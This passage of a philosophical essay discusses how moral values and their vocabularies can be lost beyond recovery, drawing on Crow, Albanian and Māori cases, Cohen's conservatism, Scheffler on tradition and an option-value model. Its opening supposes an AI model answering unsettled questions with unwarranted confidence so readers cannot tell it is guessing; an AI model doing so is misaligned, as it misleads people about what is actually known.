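But an AI model's fluency also creates a danger. Where the sources don't settle a case, such as a Crow warrior touching a sleeping enemy, a careful scholar would leave the question open. A model might answer confidently, and readers couldn't tell that it was guessing. If enough people relied on such guesses, they might never notice that nobody competent was left to ask. They would then have a new practice under an old name, while believing they had recovered the old one.

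### Errors in small languages

Machine-made text has already begun to fill the records of some living languages. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Wikipedia is one of the few large sources of text in many small languages, so developers are likely to train new models on it, and those models are likely to reproduce the errors.

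So far, the damage is to the written record and to the models, and people who speak these languages at home can still recognize a bad translation. The damage would matter far more after the last speakers had died. Comparing sources helped David Costa correct the Jesuits' spellings of Miami words, but comparison doesn't work if a thousand pages all repeat the same error. Later readers may also be unable to tell which pages are unreliable. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a person can take all of an article's substance from a model and write it in her own words, and software that detects AI-written text would not flag it.

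Archivists could prevent much of this by keeping dated copies of texts from before about 2022 and labeling what came later. Communities can also build their own tools. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases and used the recordings to develop software that transcribes the language. It has kept control of the data so that outside companies can't use it without permission. With transcripts, a learner could search decades of broadcasts for elders using the word *utu* and hear what they were talking about. She could then ask a living speaker whether she had understood.

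Few communities are in this position. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that mainstream devices and software lack support for more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. The Māori project also depended on speakers, a broadcaster and a public that wanted the language, the same conditions that helped earlier revivals. AI seems likely to make recovery easier where these conditions exist and to produce convincing imitations where they don't.

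### Whether anyone would be left outside

Most earlier losses were local, so what one group lost, another often kept. When the Crow wanted a Sun Dance again, the Shoshone still had one, and monks and priests went on using the word "accidie" after it faded from ordinary speech. AI might be different because the same few models help people in many communities at once. If Catholics, Crow and Albanians all wrote with the same assistant, they could lose similar words in the same few decades and have no neighbor to learn from.

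There is little evidence that this is happening. Religious orders, traditional villages and families that keep the Sabbath have strong reasons to keep teaching their values, whatever an assistant suggests. The lack of digital support for most languages even offers some protection, since a model can hardly narrow the moral vocabulary of people who can't use it in their own language. But many of these communities are fragile for other reasons. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) argues that political exclusion is what endangers small languages and that AI will do nothing to change it. If such communities disappear, AI could make the loss harder to reverse even if it didn't cause it.

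Both this claim and the claim that the records would be too poor are conjectures about the future, but researchers could test the second one now. They could choose a value that a community still lives by, such as the elders' understanding of besa in the Shala Valley, and ask outsiders to judge fifty new cases using only written records and a model trained on them. The elders would judge the same cases separately. If the outsiders agreed with the elders nearly as often as the elders agreed with each other, records and models could preserve much more of a value than the pessimists think. The researchers should also include some cases that the elders consider unsettled, to see whether the model answers them confidently anyway.

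## When unrecoverable loss counts against a moral change

If outsiders could not predict the elders' judgments about besa, people in northern Albania would have reason to think that besa could disappear for good. They would still have to decide whether that was a reason to keep it. Someone might say that only the quality of life after a change matters, so a lost value counts for nothing if something better replaces it. An influential argument against this view starts from the examples of statues and an Oxford college.

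### Cohen's bias toward what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something more valuable. He was a socialist, and by conservatism he meant an attitude to valuable things, not a political program.

Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to make a slightly better one. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would do it. Cohen thought this would mistreat the first statue, as if it were a mere container for beauty. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) contrasts things like the statue with money. Someone who loses one ten-dollar bill and finds another has no reason for regret, because the bills are only a means to other things.

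Cohen called this a thing's particular value. He distinguished it from personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone, as with a pencil eraser he was fond of. He also thought people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit themselves. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) explain in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that a large enough improvement can outweigh the bias, though people should still lament what they lose. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias.

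Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of a collection of Cohen's essays, expresses the bias as a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing gets for being there. People should replace it only if:

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose a custom is worth 10 and gets an extra weight of 3 because it already exists, so it counts as 13. A replacement worth 12 is not good enough, but one worth 14 is. But any replacement also gets the extra weight once people adopt it. If they mistakenly adopt the one worth 12, it then counts as 15, and they have reason to refuse the one worth 14 that they should have chosen.

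Cohen's argument is therefore strongest before people lose a value, and afterwards it favors whatever replaced that value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, notes that Cohen accepted this result but considered it a shortcoming. Quigley prefers to explain the bias toward what already exists by attachment. People who lose something they are attached to usually want it back, but want it less as they get used to the replacement. On his account, a Crow elder in 1890 had a stronger reason to want the old war honors back than his great-grandchildren have.

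### From statues to values

Cohen wanted people to care about a beautiful statue itself, not just its beauty. His argument is therefore a reason to preserve particular things that have value, but it is unclear whether it is also a reason to preserve a kind of value. If Joseph Raz is right that a value can outlast its practice, the end of the practice doesn't destroy the value, and people lose only their ability to recognize it or live by it.

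One way to extend the argument is to treat a practice as a particular thing with its own history, as Cohen did with All Souls College, Oxford. He didn't mind some changes to the college, but he wanted it to remain what it was, even if a different sort of college would do more for research. The Kanun and the Sun Dance are institutions of roughly this kind.

Pugh and his co-authors suspect that history explains much of the resistance to replacement in such cases. They imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use the material for a better statue, *Eve*. Most people would object, but they would object much less if he had only just finished *Eve* and wanted to reuse its material for something better still. If so, a five-century-old custom has a stronger claim to be preserved than an equally good one adopted last year. That seems right as an account of affection, but people who have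 suffered under a custom for five centuries may reasonably think its age counts against it.

Nebel's discussion of pleasure suggests another way that loss can count against a change. Nobody minds trading one pleasant sensation for a slightly better one. But suppose people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and became better at intellectual pleasure. Nebel thinks this would be regrettable in itself, even if they felt better overall, because a whole kind of pleasure would be gone. One could say the same about the monks' glad care for spiritual good. A monk who misses one evening's prayer has lost little, but if nobody could care about prayer in that way, a kind of good would be missing from human life.

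The intuition is probably less reliable than it feels. Nebel's readers know about sexual pleasure and most would be sorry to lose it, but hardly anyone regrets lacking a pleasure they have never heard of.

### Scheffler on the reasons traditions give

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that some of the strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from the wish to preserve what people already value. According to Nebel, Scheffler holds that valuing something involves attachment, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. On this view, a British officer in 1820 could value the code of honor he knew, but not the one that would replace it.

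On Scheffler's account, only people who hold a value have a reason to preserve it, although Nebel points out that others have reason not to harm them by taking away what they care about. Once the last person who cared has died, nobody has either reason. The account therefore supports the claims of people who still hold the value, but it gives little support to anyone who regrets a loss on behalf of people who will never know about it.

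In a 2010 essay, "The Normativity of Tradition", Scheffler asked why people treat what their tradition calls for as something they have reason to do. Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, explains why this is puzzling. If the reason is only that people acted this way in the past, it is a poor one, since people have done all sorts of things. If the reason is that the tradition contains a good principle, a stranger could follow the principle without caring about the tradition.

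Scheffler replies that following a tradition has benefits of its own. A community gets more from a day of rest if everyone rests on the same day. A tradition also holds more experience than anyone could gain in a lifetime. It helps people organize their time, keep their integrity and feel that they belong. Some people follow a tradition out of loyalty to someone who cared about it.

Kumar objects that these benefits explain why people follow traditions but not why they should, a question Scheffler deliberately left open. Several of the benefits also look like means to something else, and a different tradition might provide them. The accumulated experience seems the most important benefit for unrecoverable loss, because people can rely on it without being able to say what it contains. A community that drops a tradition may learn its purpose only when an old problem returns. Kumar reasonably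 adds that new situations often have no precedent, so old experience may not help.

### Values that depended on killing

A tradition can provide all of these benefits without being decent. Feuding families in Albania also had shared conventions, a sense of belonging and loyalty to their dead. The old Crow Sun Dance helped a mourner take revenge, which meant killing someone from another tribe.

Some values may be better off unthinkable. Imagine two men whose sisters have each left a husband. One man considers killing his sister to protect the family's honor and decides against it. The idea never occurs to the other man. The second man is a better brother, and his sister is safer. A society also shouldn't have to depend on men deciding against such killings every time.

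Cohen could accept most of this, since his bias protects only things that have value and gives way to justice. But he also said that he would not want to eliminate every bad human trait, such as envy, partly because bad traits are part of what makes people the creatures they are. British officers gave up the duel and kept a gentleman's honesty and courage, though a defender of dueling might similarly say that nobody could. It was much harder to separate Crow bravery from war.

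Bader asks whether Cohen's bias should also work in reverse, so that existing bad things count as worse than they are. If it did, people would have reason to keep making things worse. If a custom worth −10 counted as −13 because it existed, they would have reason to replace it with one worth −12. The new custom would then count as −15, so they would have reason to replace it with one worth −14, and so on. Reformers do better to judge a bad custom by how bad it actually is and to look carefully at what would follow it. In northern Albania, for example, the duty of revenge outlasted the councils that could end a feud.

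### Understanding a value that nobody should live by

"Unthinkable" can mean that nobody would consider acting on a value, or that nobody can understand why anyone ever did. When a value is harmful, most of the benefit comes from people no longer considering acting on it, and no longer understanding it has drawbacks. A judge who can't understand why a family would kill a daughter over its honor may mistake a planned killing for one man's rage. People who think only monsters could have enforced caste distinctions may not notice when they do something similar themselves.

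In principle, people can keep their understanding of a value without living by it, which A. W. Moore calls a disengaged grasp of a concept. Historians, for example, can understand dueling without fighting duels. The return of the Albanian feuds shows that people can start following a remembered rule again, but a scholar in a library who studies the Kanun, the customary code behind those feuds, has no neighbors pressing him to take revenge.

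A society can preserve books, court records and interviews about a moral code while ending the social pressure to follow it. Later readers will be worse at judging doubtful cases under the code, but that loss seems acceptable when the code is about whom to kill.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

Often people don't yet know whether a value is harmful, useful or both. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. A developer who builds on a wilderness cannot restore it, but people may learn later that it was worth more than they thought. Arrow and Fisher showed that this possibility gives even someone who doesn't mind taking risks a reason to be cautious. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

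Suppose every household in a village must take in any traveler who knocks. Dropping this duty would be worth 10 to the villagers in each of two periods, and keeping it would be worth 0. But with chance *p*, they will learn before the second period that war is about to fill the roads with refugees, which would make the duty worth 40 in that period.

| Choice | First period | Second period (average) | Total | Total if *p* = 0.4 |
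|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the duty permanently | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10(1 − p) + 40p | 10 + 30p | 22 |
| Drop it reversibly | 10 | 10(1 − p) + 40p | 20 + 30p | 32 |

Waiting is better than a permanent change if 10 + 30*p* is more than 20, or *p* is more than one third. A reversible change is better than either, because the villagers gain from it immediately and can still go back.

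If *p* is 0.4, the villagers should wait only because they will know more before they have to choose. If they had to commit in advance to keeping the duty in both periods, they could expect only 16, so they would do better to drop it.

The totals don't show who bears the losses from waiting. In this example, each household gives up a little comfort. If the custom were a blood feud, people would die during another period of waiting, and they could not benefit from any option the village had kept open.

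### When nobody can ask for the value back

Losing a concept, unlike losing a wilderness, can leave people unable to regret the loss. People who have built on a valley can still look at old photographs and wish they hadn't. But if the villagers no longer understand why anyone felt bound to open the door to a stranger, news of the refugees won't make them want the duty back. They may call the government or feel sorry for the refugees without thinking that they have failed in anything themselves.

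The example can include this difficulty. Let *q* be the chance that, after a supposedly reversible change, the villagers could still recognize what the old duty was worth. They now go back only if the refugees come and they see the point of the duty, so the change is worth:

20 + 30pq

If *q* is 1, the result is the same as before. If *q* is 0, the reversible change is worth 20, the same as the permanent one, even if every traveler's bed is still in place. Waiting becomes the best choice when *p*(1 − *q*) is more than one third, which for a *p* of 0.4 means a *q* below one sixth.

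Later contentment is therefore weak evidence that nothing was lost. The villagers' grandchildren would be content if the duty had been worthless, but they might be just as content if it had been valuable and they could no longer tell. Lear, writing about the Crow, raised a similar worry that a people can lose the perspective it needs to describe its loss. Contentment is better evidence when people still understand what they gave up. For example, Victorian officers knew what a duel was and did not miss it.

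The feelings of people who still hold a value aren't conclusive either. Quigley points out that people get attached to things of no particular worth, and someone who has never known another way of life may be content with a bad one. John Stuart Mill proposed settling which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. For a moral change, that would mean asking the generation that lived through it. Their testimony is probably the best available, but they are bound to prefer some things because they were young at the time, and the chance to ask them lasts only a few decades.

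### Who should check, and when

One might propose that a moral change is legitimate only if people could later reverse it. Applying this rule requires checking beforehand whether people will still be able to explain the old value to a skeptic, and whether anyone will be left who can teach it. Waiting to see whether people ask to go back would not work, because if the change completely destroyed their understanding of the old value, they would not ask, and the change would pass the test.

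People who hold a value are best placed to say what would disappear with it, but some of them may benefit from keeping it. A bajraktar in the Albanian highlands would have been a poor judge of whether his villagers could tolerate his authority for another generation. In Hawaii, women at court had little reason to keep obeying the eating taboo while someone studied its meaning. Outsiders can be just as unreliable, as the missionaries who banned Lardil initiation were. Linguists may make the opposite mistake by trying to save a language that its speakers have chosen to give up.

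A sensible arrangement would let the people who hold the value describe it, and give those harmed by the practice the larger say in how long to delay the change. Outsiders could help record the value. Recording seldom requires any delay, so it is much easier to justify than prolonging a harmful practice. Paying a few elders to teach would preserve more of their judgment than an archive could.

One objection to making reversibility a strict condition on moral change is that every moral change closes options. Children who grow up thinking slavery is an outrage can't also grow up at ease with it. Keeping a custom such as feuding closes options too, because the people killed can no longer reconsider their values. The objection seems decisive, since the abolitionists did not want slavery to remain an option and it would be absurd to hold that against them.

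This objection is less effective against a weaker rule, that people should not needlessly prevent their successors from understanding what was given up. The American abolitionist Theodore Weld would have had no trouble following that rule. In 1839 he published a book full of extracts from slaveholders' own newspapers, and historians can still use it to study how slaveholders wrote about the people they owned.
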